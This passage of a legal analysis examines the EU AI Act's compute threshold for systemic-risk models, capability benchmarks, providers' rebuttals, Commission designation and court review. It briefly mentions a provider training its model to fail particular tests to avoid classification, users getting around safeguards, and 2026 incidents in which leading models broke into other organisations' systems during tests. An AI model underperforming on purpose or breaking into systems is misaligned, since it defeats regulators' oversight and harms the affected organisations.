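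Another option is to tie the threshold to the largest known run, for example at a tenth of it. With Grok 4 as the reference, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This needs no committee, but developers couldn't be sure what threshold would apply when they finished training. The threshold would also depend on what the leading companies disclosed, and they could time their announcements to move it. The study's main text leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body instead, and its summary combines this with the twice-yearly reviews. Regulators could publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall, so that developers aren't surprised mid-run.

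**The case for keeping 10^25.** The study accepts that the present threshold may be reasonable if legislators want to cover more than the very top models. The argument about supervisory capacity is also weaker than the number of models suggests, because much of the supervision concerns companies. A provider's safety framework covers all its models, so a hundred models from 15 developers would be far easier to supervise than a hundred from a hundred developers. The AI Office sent its safety questions of August 2026 to only about ten companies.

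A low threshold also covers newcomers automatically. If it rose to 10^26 FLOP, an efficient developer using 8 × 10^25 would no longer have to notify the Commission, even if its model matched those of larger rivals. The Commission could then cover the model only by designating it.

Lowering the threshold would restore coverage of abilities that it caught in 2023, but would also cover many ordinary models. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, would cover DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model that newer ones have long surpassed. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, and suggest that the rule might then need a cut-off date to exclude old models. Their objection is convincing against a general reduction, but it doesn't address the concern about small models with one dangerous speciality.

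### Using capability tests

Companies have pressed for a higher threshold and for an alternative to compute. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the duties began on 2 August 2025. It calls direct tests of capability the best measure in principle, but accepts compute for now because benchmarks become too easy, change often and lack common standards.

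The submission therefore proposes capability tests as an optional alternative to the compute threshold. A provider could then choose whichever measure kept its model out of scope. Tests also come too late to trigger a notification before training.

It would make more sense for the Commission to use compute first to identify which training runs to watch, and then use tests of the finished model to help decide whether the extra duties should continue. For the tests, it could draw on a separate study in the Joint Research Centre's 2025 collection on how to identify high-impact capabilities. Article 51(3) also lets it add benchmarks and indicators to the Act by the same procedure it would use to change the compute figure.

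### A biology model at a tenth of the threshold

Specialised models can raise concerns at much lower training compute. One example is ESM3, which the American company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024. EvolutionaryScale trained it on billions of proteins, and it can design new ones. Its largest version took about 10^24 FLOP to train. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none.

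The argument for covering ESM3 is that protein-design tools could help someone make a more dangerous toxin or virus, and that this risk has little to do with whether the model used as much compute as a chatbot. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, took this approach by setting a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold of 10^26. ESM3's training compute was about ten times the lower threshold.

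ESM3's training compute alone doesn't show that the model poses a serious risk. Someone who can design a protein would still need laboratory skills and equipment to make and use a weapon. EvolutionaryScale also removed data on viruses and toxins before training the small version that it released openly. These points don't rule out serious risk from a later model.

Lowering the EU threshold to just under 10^24 FLOP to cover the biology model ESM3 probably wouldn't work, because Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models. ESM3 generates proteins instead of text, images or video, and its range of tasks is about as narrow as that of the chess and speech-transcription models that the Commission excludes. The lower threshold would, however, add many ordinary language models. A separate threshold for models trained on biological data would fit better, but legislators would first have to extend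 the Act beyond general-purpose models.

### How the Commission can change the figure

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to update the threshold by delegated act as algorithms and hardware improve, but these improvements can justify either lowering or raising it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to track a constant level of ability, while better hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more models exceed the threshold. The Act doesn't specify which consideration should prevail, so the Commission has a good deal of discretion.

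*Article 97* requires the European Commission to consult experts from each member state before it adopts a delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object. Either can extend that period by another three months, and the act can take effect sooner if both confirm that they won't object. A delegated act adopted in early December 2026 would normally enter into force in March 2027, or in June if either institution extends the period.

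This is much quicker than new legislation, but slow for the twice-yearly reviews that Erben and colleagues propose. If Parliament or the Council used the full six months each time, a new threshold would take effect just as the next review was due.

### The review so far

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. France has an interest in the change because two models from the French company Mistral used an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, just above the present threshold and far below 10^26. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a way for providers to rebut the presumption.

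The Commission planned to brief member states on an update to the threshold on 18 September 2025, at a meeting of the European AI Board, where their representatives coordinate on the Act. It preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of EU digital rules, and the simplification package it proposed in November did not include the threshold. Armangau (2025) reported in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that the technology industry group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the package failed to raise the "outdated compute threshold".

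In February 2026, an internal document set out which rules under the Act the Commission would work on that year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists the review of the compute threshold among the priorities. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reports that the criteria for designating models with systemic risk were among the items the Commission moved down the list. This combination is awkward because, if the Commission raises the threshold, it will rely more on designation to catch capable models below the new figure, so clear criteria will matter more.

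Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. The July 2026 amendment did not change the figure, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted or published a change by early December.

### What a change would mean for models already notified

The Act has no rules on how a new threshold would affect existing notifications, so the delegated act itself would ideally settle this.

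If the Commission raised the figure to 10^26 FLOP, a model such as Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, would no longer fall under the presumption. The model could still have high-impact capabilities, because compute is only evidence of them, but the Commission would lose its simplest ground for classifying it. The Commission would presumably either take such models off its list or designate the ones it was still concerned about. Until then, a cautious provider would keep following the extra rules. An open-source provider whose model lost the classification could regain its exemption from some of the general duties.

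A higher threshold would probably not excuse earlier breaches. A company that failed to notify the Commission of a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model in 2025 broke the rule in force at the time, though it could argue for a smaller fine if the Commission had since decided that such models needed less attention.

If the threshold were lowered to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, models between the old and new thresholds would meet the requirement on the day the change took effect, and their providers would apparently have two weeks to notify. They might have to notify even earlier, because they would know the change was coming once the objection period had ended. Providers that had kept no detailed records because their models were well below 10^25 FLOP would have to reconstruct their compute, including the compute used to generate any synthetic data they had discarded.

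The Commission would also have to revise its guidelines on modified models. They set a fixed limit of a third of 10^25 FLOP for companies that modify a model with systemic risk and can't estimate the compute used to train it. If the threshold rose tenfold and this limit stayed the same, a company could become the provider of a modified model after adding compute equal to about 3% of the new threshold.

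## Arguing that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk

Unless the Commission raises the threshold, a provider must notify it of any new model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, even one far weaker than the leading models. Under Article 52(2), the provider can use the same notification to argue against the classification by trying to show that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics".

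Carey points out that the classification is binary, with no middle tier of lighter duties. A provider's argument therefore removes either all of the systemic-risk duties or none of them, even if it fails only narrowly.

### How the procedure works

The European Commission describes the following steps in its guidelines:

1. The provider sends its arguments with the notification, so it normally has no more than two weeks to prepare them.
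2. The Commission assesses the arguments. In the meantime, the provider must comply with all the duties for models with systemic risk.
3. If the Commission plans to reject the arguments, it sends the provider a draft of its decision. The provider can respond and can see the Commission's file, apart from confidential material.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments and gives reasons either way.

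The rights in the third step come from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, not from the AI Act. The European Commission's implementing regulation sets a minimum of 21 days for replies only before a fine, so there is no fixed period for responding to a draft rejection.

The Commission has no deadline for deciding whether to accept the provider's arguments. A delay hurts the provider because its duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for classification, so a provider that did nothing while it waited will have been in breach the whole time.

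Acceptance, by contrast, ends the duties only from the day the Commission informs the provider. This is slightly odd, because if the Commission agrees that a model lacks high-impact capabilities, the model arguably never met the condition in Article 51 and its provider never owed the duties. But the Commission treats the presumption as binding until it decides otherwise. A provider that skipped its duties and whose argument was later accepted could test this point in court, but at considerable risk.

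### How much the provider has to prove

Article 52 requires the provider to present "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk. If a provider disputes that its model has high-impact capabilities, the European Commission asks whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption that it does. The word "manifestly" is not in Article 52, although the EU's Digital Markets Act has a similar test.

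Calling a presumption into question takes less evidence than disproving it, but "manifestly" suggests that the doubt must be obvious, so close cases would fail. Suppose the leading models score 80% on a difficult test, and results vary by three percentage points between runs. A model that scores 77% might be as good as the leaders, so its provider would probably lose. The provider of a model that scores 50% would have a much stronger case, at least on that test.

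Under Article 52(3), the Commission must reject a provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently supported and the provider has not demonstrated that the model poses no systemic risk. There is no corresponding rule on when the Commission must accept arguments, which seems to leave it some discretion over those that are well supported but not conclusive.

### The main ground: the model is not among the most advanced

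The simplest argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to those capabilities, so a model without them can't pose systemic risk in the legal sense, whatever other harm it might do.

Article 52(2) refers to a model that poses no systemic risk "although it meets that requirement", meaning the requirement of having high-impact capabilities. Read literally, this covers only a provider that concedes the capabilities but denies the risk. The Commission also accepts the argument that a model lacks the capabilities. This is sensible, because Article 51(2) only presumes that a model above the threshold has them, and that presumption would be a fixed rule if providers could not contest it.

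The European Commission expects a provider to submit what it knows at the time about the model's achieved or expected capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. It also strongly advises providers to describe:

- the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training examples
- how they selected and processed the data, and how they trained the model
- the types of input and output, such as text or images
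- the tools the model is likely to use, and how much text it can process at once.

These details help the Commission judge whether the scores are believable. For example, a model might do badly on programming tasks when it can only write an answer, but much better when it can run its code and correct the errors. Scores from tests without tools would then understate what the finished product can do.

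Companies that modify a model with high-impact capabilities can presumably use the same procedure. A company that removed most of a model's knowledge to make it small and cheap could have good evidence that the new version lacks those capabilities.

### How a capability comparison could work

The Commission has not set a benchmark score that separates the most advanced models from the rest. Another external study for the Joint Research Centre, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), suggests combining several test results into one score and comparing it with the score of a reference model that the regulator chooses.

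Their example uses four tests: MMLU-Pro (knowledge questions with ten possible answers), GPQA-diamond (questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes), the hardest level of the mathematics test MATH, and the programming test HumanEval. They ran these on 33 models and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of results that best captures the differences between models. The formula is:

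**Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25**

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered 73.2%, 35.9%, 45.2% and 82.9% of the questions correctly:

2.60 × 0.732 + 3.27 × 0.359 + 2.30 × 0.452 + 1.98 × 0.829 − 5.25 ≈ 0.51

The study gives 0.52, because it used unrounded weights. Its reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 0.99, so Llama would not have had high-impact capabilities on this measure, although Meta used almost four times the threshold to train it. Two models below the threshold did better than GPT-4o:

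| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Position relative to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | Undisclosed | 2.79 | Above |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.83 | Above |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.11 | Above |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 0.99 | Reference |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.52 | Below |

Removing any one of the tests changed the ranking of models little. The choice of reference model matters far more. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, reach the required level when GPT-4o is the reference, but only two do when it is o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o arbitrarily, to illustrate the method, and leave the real choice to the regulator. They recommend updating the tests and the required score every six months.

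A low score can also result from a bad test. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored −2.66, near the bottom of the list, because it kept reaching its word limit before giving an answer. The researchers acknowledge this fault, but a provider seeking an exclusion would have little reason to correct one like it. The provider might also train its model to fail particular tests. The study proposes banning training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and letting the regulator's result prevail if the regulator gets better performance with the same method.

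Tests also have to be difficult enough to show a gap between models. In 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected that the best models were close to the maximum score on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval. When all the leading models score 97% on a test, a much weaker model might score 94% and seem about as capable. A provider that wants to show its model lags therefore has to choose the newest and hardest tests, even though the results will make the model look bad to customers.

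### Proving low capability before training is finished

A provider that notifies on time may not yet have a model to test, so the European Commission accepts forecasts "based on scaling analyses". The provider trains a series of small models with the same methods, for example with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and measures how the results improve with compute. It then extends the trend to the planned model.

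Erben and colleagues found that such forecasts are least reliable for single tasks, and Hobbhahn and colleagues describe predicting capabilities from scaling laws as still "elusive". The small models also provide little evidence about the effects of later reinforcement learning.

The provider has to show that its model will stay below a certain level, so uncertainty in the forecast counts against the provider. If it forecasts a score of 50%, give or take 10 points, and the leading models score 80%, even the top of its range, 60%, is well below their score. If it forecasts 72% with the same margin, the range reaches 82%, and it can't rule out that its model will match them. Two providers with equally good forecasting methods could therefore get different outcomes, depending on how far behind the leading models they expect their own to be.

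The provider may be able to add the finished model's scores later. Article 52(2) requires the arguments to come with the notification, but it doesn't expressly prevent the provider from sending more evidence for them afterwards. If the Commission takes several months to prepare a draft rejection, training may have ended by then, and the provider could include the scores in its response. The Commission also has good reason to wait for them before it accepts a forecast.

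### "Exceptionally" and a standard that keeps rising

The European Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, not with a fixed level of capability. It considers how strongly the model's compute suggests that it is one of them and how far that compute exceeds the threshold.

This helps providers just above the threshold more each year. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP used more than half as much compute as GPT-4, a leading model in 2023. Based on Epoch AI's trend, the largest training run by July 2026 would have used about 200 times as much compute as the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model.

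The word "exceptionally" is harder to reconcile with such a generous reading. Legislators seem to have expected almost every model above the threshold to pose systemic risk. But dozens of models, including earlier generations, now exceed it. If a provider only has to show that its model is well behind the leaders, most providers with models above the threshold might succeed, and exclusion would no longer be exceptional.

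Lagging behind also may not be a "specific characteristic" of a model, since it depends on what competitors release. The same model, unchanged, could fail the test in January and pass it in December. On a strict view, the Commission should update an outdated threshold by delegated act rather than exclude models one by one.

The Commission's reading is still the better one. The Act presumes only that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities, and it defines those capabilities by comparison with the best models, so a provider must be able to offer evidence about that comparison. "Exceptionally" can then describe how rarely legislators expected such arguments to succeed, without limiting how often they may. A court could take the stricter view, and the conflict will grow as long as the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP.

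A rising standard also has drawbacks for safety. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe a "moving target problem" in which models lose their classification when better ones appear, even though their risks and uses have not changed. If progress stalls and many models reach a similar level, it becomes unclear which count as the most advanced.

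An old model may not lose its classification so easily. Its compute remains above the threshold, so the presumption still applies, and Article 52(2) lets the provider contest it only when notifying the Commission. Only providers whose models the Commission has designated can request a reassessment after six months. A leading model from 2025 could therefore still be subject to the extra duties in 2028, while a stronger model from 2027 avoids them because it was already behind the leaders when its provider notified the Commission.

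### Whether systemic risk needs separate proof

A provider could instead concede that its model is among the most advanced and argue that it still poses no systemic risk. Article 51 seems to leave little room for this argument, because high-impact capabilities are enough for classification. Hacker and colleagues argue, however, that classification also requires the model to pose systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it.

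Article 52(2) gives their argument some support, since letting a provider show the absence of systemic risk would be pointless if capabilities alone settled the matter. However, recital 111, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces, extends the presumption from capabilities to systemic risk itself, and Article 52 requires the provider to demonstrate the absence of risk. So even if Hacker and colleagues are right, the Commission would probably not have to prove systemic risk for each model above the threshold.

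Their argument would mainly change what a provider can usefully say. They consider several ways a risk could be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, as the definition requires, and conclude that it qualifies only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in weaker ones. Suppose an older model and a new one each raise an attacker's chance of making a chemical weapon from 1% to 2%. The new model poses a real danger, but not one specific to it. A provider could try to show that the same is true of its model for every kind of systemic risk.

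This would be a strange result for Hacker and colleagues, whose main complaint is that the Act covers too few models. They would prefer legislators to define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, and then use separate criteria, such as compute, benchmark scores, release date or company size, to decide who has the extra duties. A provider whose model was just above 10^25 FLOP would then fall under the rules because lawmakers had chosen that figure, and would have less room to dispute it.

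### Why safeguards don't count

The European Commission does not let a provider avoid classification by pointing to safety measures it has taken or plans to take, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. In the Commission's view, a model with such measures still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The provider can use the same measures to meet those duties.

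If a provider could win an exclusion because of its safeguards, it would no longer have a legal duty to maintain them. It could qualify with a strict filter and relax the filter a year later. The Commission could reverse its decision, but only after it learned of the change. Safeguards can also fail even if the provider changes nothing, for example when users find ways around them or someone steals the model's weights.

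Hacker and colleagues, by contrast, accept in principle that one of the most advanced models might pose no systemic risk, and give "near-perfect guardrails" as a possible reason. The wording of Article 52(2) doesn't exclude this, since training a model to refuse requests changes its parameters and arguably gives it a "specific characteristic". A filter that runs outside the model would be harder to describe that way.

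Current safeguards are far from perfect, though. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) reports that many models failed more than 10% of the time on AI Luminate, a set of prompts meant to draw out dangerous or illegal answers. It also finds that tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. A provider whose safeguards were nearly perfect would therefore struggle to prove it.

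The line between a safeguard and a missing ability isn't always clear. For example, a developer might remove all texts on dangerous viruses from its training data so that the model never learns about them. The developer does this for safety, but it also makes the model less capable. The Commission asks about data selection, so this filtering should be admissible as evidence about capabilities, though it wouldn't help much if the model were among the best at everything else.

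### Three hypothetical models

**A model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, well behind the leaders.** This provider has the best chance of success. Its compute exceeds the threshold by only 20% and is a tiny fraction of what the leaders use. The provider still needs test results, because DeepSeek-V3 shows how well an efficient model can perform with even less compute. If the model trails by a wide margin on a range of difficult tests, both with and without tools, the Commission should accept the arguments under its own guidelines. The main legal danger is that a court might find nothing exceptional about an average model.

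The provider should also check its calculation before making this argument. If a more careful count based on better records gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well within the 30% margin, the provider has no compute-based duty to notify and nothing to rebut.

If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP works only in a narrow domain, such as weather forecasting, it isn't a general-purpose model and its provider has no presumption to rebut. The case is harder if the model can discuss most subjects but its developer trained it mainly on chemistry. It might be mediocre in general and better than any other model at planning chemical reactions.

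The Act doesn't specify whether a model must match the leaders in every ability or in just one important ability. A model that matches the leaders in only one could fall well below the required level on an average like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, and they warn that tests must cover the abilities of interest. Vanschoren similarly points out that a model can be unremarkable on general tests and still help with an attack, and would have regulators test models for high-risk fields more closely, whatever their general ability.

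The outcome should therefore depend on the domain. The argument ought to fail for a model specialised in chemistry or hacking, because its one outstanding ability is the kind that makes leading models dangerous. The provider of a model specialised in translating literature would have a reasonable case, since that narrow strength seems to be the sort of "specific characteristic" Article 52(2) is meant to cover. In both cases, the provider would have to explain why training with five times the threshold compute did not produce a more capable model.

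The provider of a leading model with strong safeguards would lose under the guidelines, because it can't deny the model's capabilities and the Commission won't consider the safeguards. If a court adopted the view of Hacker and colleagues, the provider could at least present its evidence, but that evidence would have to cover every systemic risk, including loss of control. This would be very difficult after the incidents of 2026, in which leading developers' models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

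### What happens after an exclusion

An exclusion depends on the facts that justified it. In its decision, the Commission will require the provider to notify it again if any of those facts changes substantially, or if the provider knows that one will. The provider must also do so if the Commission turns out to have relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then change its acceptance to a rejection.

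The provider's own work could undermine the case for excluding the model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, whereas progress by competitors widens the gap between that model and the leaders. Since later training belongs to the same model, a few months of reinforcement learning could improve an excluded model until it rivals the leaders. Giving it new tools or letting it process much longer texts might also be a substantial change. The guidelines don't specify how much improvement is too much or how quickly the provider must report it, so providers will have to look for both in the Commission's decision.

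The Commission can also designate an excluded model later, using the wider criteria in Annex XIII. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, from the same Joint Research Centre collection, explains that some risks, such as those from a biased model, become systemic when very many people use the model. A model excluded because it is less capable than the leading models could therefore still be designated if it becomes popular.

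### No known cases

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of any provider filing such arguments or of the Commission deciding on them. Arab 48's October report on the replies to the first information requests mentions no dispute over classification.

No provider is known to have made this argument, but some may have. Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to publish the arguments it receives or its decisions on them. Providers also have little reason to publicise a filing, since they would usually be arguing that their model is much worse than the competition.

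## Designation by the Commission, reassessment and challenge in court

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. It can do this for a model below the threshold, a model it earlier excluded, or one whose provider never notified the Commission. Because a designation is a formal decision about one company's model, that company can challenge it in the EU's courts.

### Two kinds of designation

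According to its guidelines, the European Commission can designate a model in two cases. Article 52(4) covers models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. Article 52(1) covers models that met the capability condition but whose providers breached their duty to notify.

| | Article 52(4) | Article 52(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for designation | Equivalent capabilities or impact under Annex XIII | Provider failed to notify |
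| Extra duties begin | When the Commission informs the provider | When the model met the capability condition |
| Provider can request reassessment | Yes, after six months | No |

Suppose two companies release models in the EU on 1 March and the Commission designates both models on 1 December. The first model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train but has become very popular, and its provider's extra duties begin on 1 December. The second took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and its provider never notified the Commission. That provider has had the extra duties since March at the latest, so it could be nine months behind on them and could also be fined for failing to notify.

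The AI Act gives providers no time to comply after designation, so a provider could be in breach on the first day. By contrast, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law on the largest online platforms, gives companies six months, according to the General Court of the European Union's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026). In practice, an AI provider should have some warning, because its right under the EU Charter to comment before an adverse decision also applies to designation under the AI Act.

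Of the two provisions, Article 52(4) better fits an unusually efficient model that is below the threshold but as capable as the leading models. The Commission currently asks for notification only on the basis of compute, so it could hardly accuse the provider of a breach and backdate the duties.

The Commission can designate a model under Article 52(4) on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. The article refers only to alerts about a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Under Article 90, the panel can also send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for classification. The omission of these alerts from Article 52(4) should make little difference, since the Commission can act on the same information on its own initiative. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to designate the model.

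### The Annex XIII criteria

Annex XIII, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* page reproduces, tells the Commission to consider seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the dataset, for example in tokens
- training compute, in FLOP or inferred from the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the types of input and output, and the state of the art for each
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
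- reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model
- the number of registered end users.

The first three criteria overlap heavily and give the Commission little additional reason to designate a model below the threshold, unless the model's dataset is unusually good. Cost and energy figures could help the Commission when a provider won't disclose its training compute.

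The fourth criterion gives biological sequences as an example of a special type of input or output. Legislators evidently thought that a model's danger might come from what it produces rather than from its size. But only general-purpose models can be designated, so a specialised protein model such as ESM3 would probably remain outside the Act.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the decision should rest on an "overall assessment" of the criteria. The annex doesn't weight the criteria or set a minimum score. A model with 10,000 business users therefore doesn't automatically pose systemic risk. That number of users creates a presumption only about the model's reach, and the Commission still has to explain why the model as a whole is comparable to the most advanced ones.

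Counting registered users also favours some ways of distributing a model over others. A company that sells API access to a small, cheap model might easily pass 10,000 business customers, while an open-weight model could have millions of downloads and no registered users.

Whether reach alone can justify designation is disputed. Suppose a chatbot model of average ability has 60 million users in the EU and gives many of them biased information about elections. Article 51 allows designation for an "impact" equivalent to high-impact capabilities, but the Act defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities. Hacker and colleagues argue that Annex XIII, despite its broader criteria, remains tied to the most advanced models. On that view, the provider could argue that the risk isn't systemic in the legal sense because weaker models have the same bias.

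The Commission could reply that "or an impact" would then mean nothing. That is probably the stronger argument, since EU courts generally avoid readings that leave part of a provision without effect. A designation based only on popularity would still be harder to defend than one that also cited strong test results.

### Asking for a reassessment

Under Article 52(5), a provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation, but only after at least six months. It must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A fall from 12,000 business customers to 4,000 could count, as could the release of several much stronger models by competitors. A claim that the Commission misread a benchmark when it made the designation would not count, because that error is not new. The provider must raise it in court instead, and the deadline for doing so falls well before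 the six months are up.

The Commission must take the request into account, but it doesn't have to reassess the model and has no deadline. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. If the Commission refuses to reassess, the Act sets no new waiting period, so the provider could apparently ask again as soon as it had further reasons.

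Article 52(5) applies only to designations under Article 52(4). Providers can't use it if they:

- failed to notify, and the Commission designated their model under Article 52(1)
- notified the Commission and accepted the classification
- contested the classification in their notification and lost.

This can favour the provider of a designated model over one that notified the Commission. If the Commission designates a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, its provider can ask under Article 52(5) for the designation to be lifted once better models appear, but a provider that notified the Commission of a similar model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has no such right. The second provider can still informally ask the Commission to reconsider, and EU institutions can generally repeal their own decisions when circumstances change.

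The DMA is more flexible, because it lets the Commission revisit any designation when the facts change substantially. For example, Meta placed further limits on Marketplace, Facebook's classified advertising service, in December 2023 and January 2024. According to the General Court of the European Union, the Commission ended Marketplace's designation in April 2025, about 15 months later. If a reassessment under the AI Act took that long, the model might already be off the market.

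### What a provider can challenge

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a company to ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul a decision addressed to it. The company normally has two months to apply after the Commission notifies it of the decision, plus a standard ten days for distance. The court can annul a decision if the Commission lacked the power to take it, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

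A company can challenge only acts with binding legal effects. The Commission's guidelines don't bind providers, so a provider that thinks they count too much compute can't challenge them directly in court. It has to wait for a decision that relies on them and argue that the Commission misread the Act.

The General Court applied this rule in July 2026 in a case about Apple's messaging service, iMessage. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital services* (2026), the Commission classified iMessage as a type of service that the DMA covers but decided not to designate Apple for it. Apple asked the court to overturn the classification, but the court refused to consider the complaint because the classification alone imposed no obligations on Apple.

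An AI provider that notifies the Commission has obligations but no decision to challenge. It can get one by sending arguments with its notification, since the Commission then has to accept or reject them. If the Commission doesn't respond, the provider can formally call on it to act under Article 265 of the treaty, then sue if it hasn't taken a position within two months. This partly makes up for the lack of a deadline for the Commission's response in the AI Act. A provider could also choose not to notify and wait for the Commission to designate its model, but it would risk a fine.

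The court also refused to let Apple use its case to attack the DMA's interoperability rules, which require gatekeepers to let other companies' products work with theirs. Those rules were a consequence of the designation, not its legal basis. Similarly, an AI provider probably couldn't overturn a designation by arguing that the adversarial testing duty is unlawful. It could question the rules on which the designation rests, such as the 10^25 threshold or Annex XIII.

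### Duties during a court case

A lawsuit doesn't suspend the provider's duties. The provider can ask for interim relief, but it must show that it has a serious case, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before judgment, and that its interests outweigh those on the other side.

TikTok's owner, ByteDance, asked for such relief after the Commission designated it under the DMA. It argued that compliance could expose strategic information about how TikTok profiles its users. The court refused in February 2024, but it gave the case a fast-track hearing, partly because the legal questions were new and of general interest, as Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling* explains. In September 2023, Amazon won a suspension of its duty to publish an archive of advertisements under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online content and platforms, but the Court of Justice reversed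 this six months later.

AI providers would probably also struggle to get interim relief against designation. Testing and cybersecurity mainly impose financial costs, which courts rarely treat as irreparable harm, and providers report to the Commission in confidence. A provider would have a better case against an order to withdraw its model.

ByteDance's case took eight months on the fast track, whereas Meta received its judgment in June 2026 on a decision from September 2023. If training compute for the largest models grows fivefold each year, it grows more than 80-fold between those two dates. A provider that wants a ruling while its model still matters commercially therefore needs the fast track, which the court grants only in urgent cases.

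### How far judges defer to the Commission

EU judges decide questions of law for themselves, such as whether "cumulative" computation includes running a reward model, and the Commission's guidelines would carry no special authority. Judges also check facts, including how many tokens a provider used.

The EU courts are more cautious when reviewing complex technical assessments. Under established case law, they look for manifest errors and don't replace the Commission's judgment with their own. But they check that the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion. They must also check that the Commission examined the case carefully and gave adequate reasons.

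A provider is therefore unlikely to win by arguing that a different benchmark would have been slightly better. It would have a stronger case if the Commission had tested the wrong version of the model, ignored results in its own file, or relied on a test whose questions had leaked into the training data. The court has full power over fines, however, and can cancel, reduce or increase them under Article 101.

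### Rebutting a presumption based on numbers

The DMA has a presumption much like the one in the AI Act. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper", with extra duties, if its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU and the company meets certain financial thresholds. ByteDance's TikTok had 125 million users in 2022. ByteDance accepted that it had crossed the thresholds but argued that it was not a gatekeeper, partly because its EU turnover was low and most of its market value came from China.

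ByteDance lost its case in the General Court of the European Union, *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024). The judges placed the burden of proof on the company and required it to call the presumption into question with a "high degree of plausibility". It could use non-numerical evidence, but only if that evidence related directly to the thresholds. Low EU turnover did not help by itself, because a company can meet the financial test through either turnover or market value.

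AI providers will probably bear the same burden of proof as companies under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), but they can use a wider range of evidence. A recital in the DMA limits what companies can rely on, while the Commission invites AI providers to submit almost any evidence relevant to a model's capabilities.

The required strength of the evidence is less certain. The judges based their high standard on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in the DMA. Article 52 of the AI Act contains only "exceptionally", and the Commission added "manifestly" in its guidelines. A provider could therefore argue for a lower standard.

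That argument could backfire. Under the DMA, a company that manifestly calls the presumption into question may get only a further investigation, and could still be designated a gatekeeper. The AI Act has no investigation stage, and the Commission's guidelines seem to treat manifest doubt as enough for an exclusion. Yet Article 52(2) requires the provider to "demonstrate" that its model poses no systemic risk. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small*, ByteDance argued on appeal that the General Court had merged two tests, one for demonstrating that a company is not a gatekeeper and an easier one for calling the presumption into question. If the Court of Justice agrees, the AI Act's wording would match the harder test.

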